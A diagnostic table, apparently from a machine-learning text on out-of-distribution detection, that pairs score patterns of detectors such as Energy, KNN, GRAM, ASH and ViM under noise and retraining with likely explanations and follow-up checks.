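The table lists common patterns relative to the plain network. Each explanation is a hypothesis to check, since different causes can produce the same scores.

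| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Energy falls, KNN holds | The last layer changed more than the features did | Retrain only the last layer with ordinary labels |
| Energy, KNN and GRAM all fall on clean near-OOD images | The features have lost differences between known and new classes | Try a weaker setting |
| Far-OOD falls, near-OOD rises | The network ignores surface patterns that mark far-OOD images, or the detector depends on activations that training changed | Compare each far-OOD set across the three detectors |
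| One logit-based detector rises, an activation-based one such as ASH falls | The detector no longer suits the network | Retune it, then test a detector without settings |
| Noisy accuracy rises, noisy ID against clean OOD falls | The classifier names noisy images correctly but the detector finds them unfamiliar | Count images both accepted and correct |
| Clean against noisy ID moves towards 50%, clean near-OOD holds | The detector has become less sensitive to noise without losing new classes | Repeat with corruptions absent from training |
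| Clean against noisy ID moves towards 50%, clean near-OOD falls | The detector has become less sensitive to both noise and new classes | Plot both scores against strength |
| AUROC holds under noise, but the clean threshold accepts fewer noisy ID images | Noise lowers all scores together | Set the threshold by noise level |
| AUROC falls far below 50% when both sides are noisy, as ViM's did on corrupted ImageNet images | Noise reverses the score, often because the detector relies on clean training statistics | Check the sign on clean images, then recompute the statistics on noisy ones |
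| Noisy accuracy rises only for the noise used in training | The network has learned that noise pattern | Test the other corruption groups |
| Area under OSCR rises, AUROC on correctly classified images falls | Better accuracy hides worse detection | Report the two factors separately |
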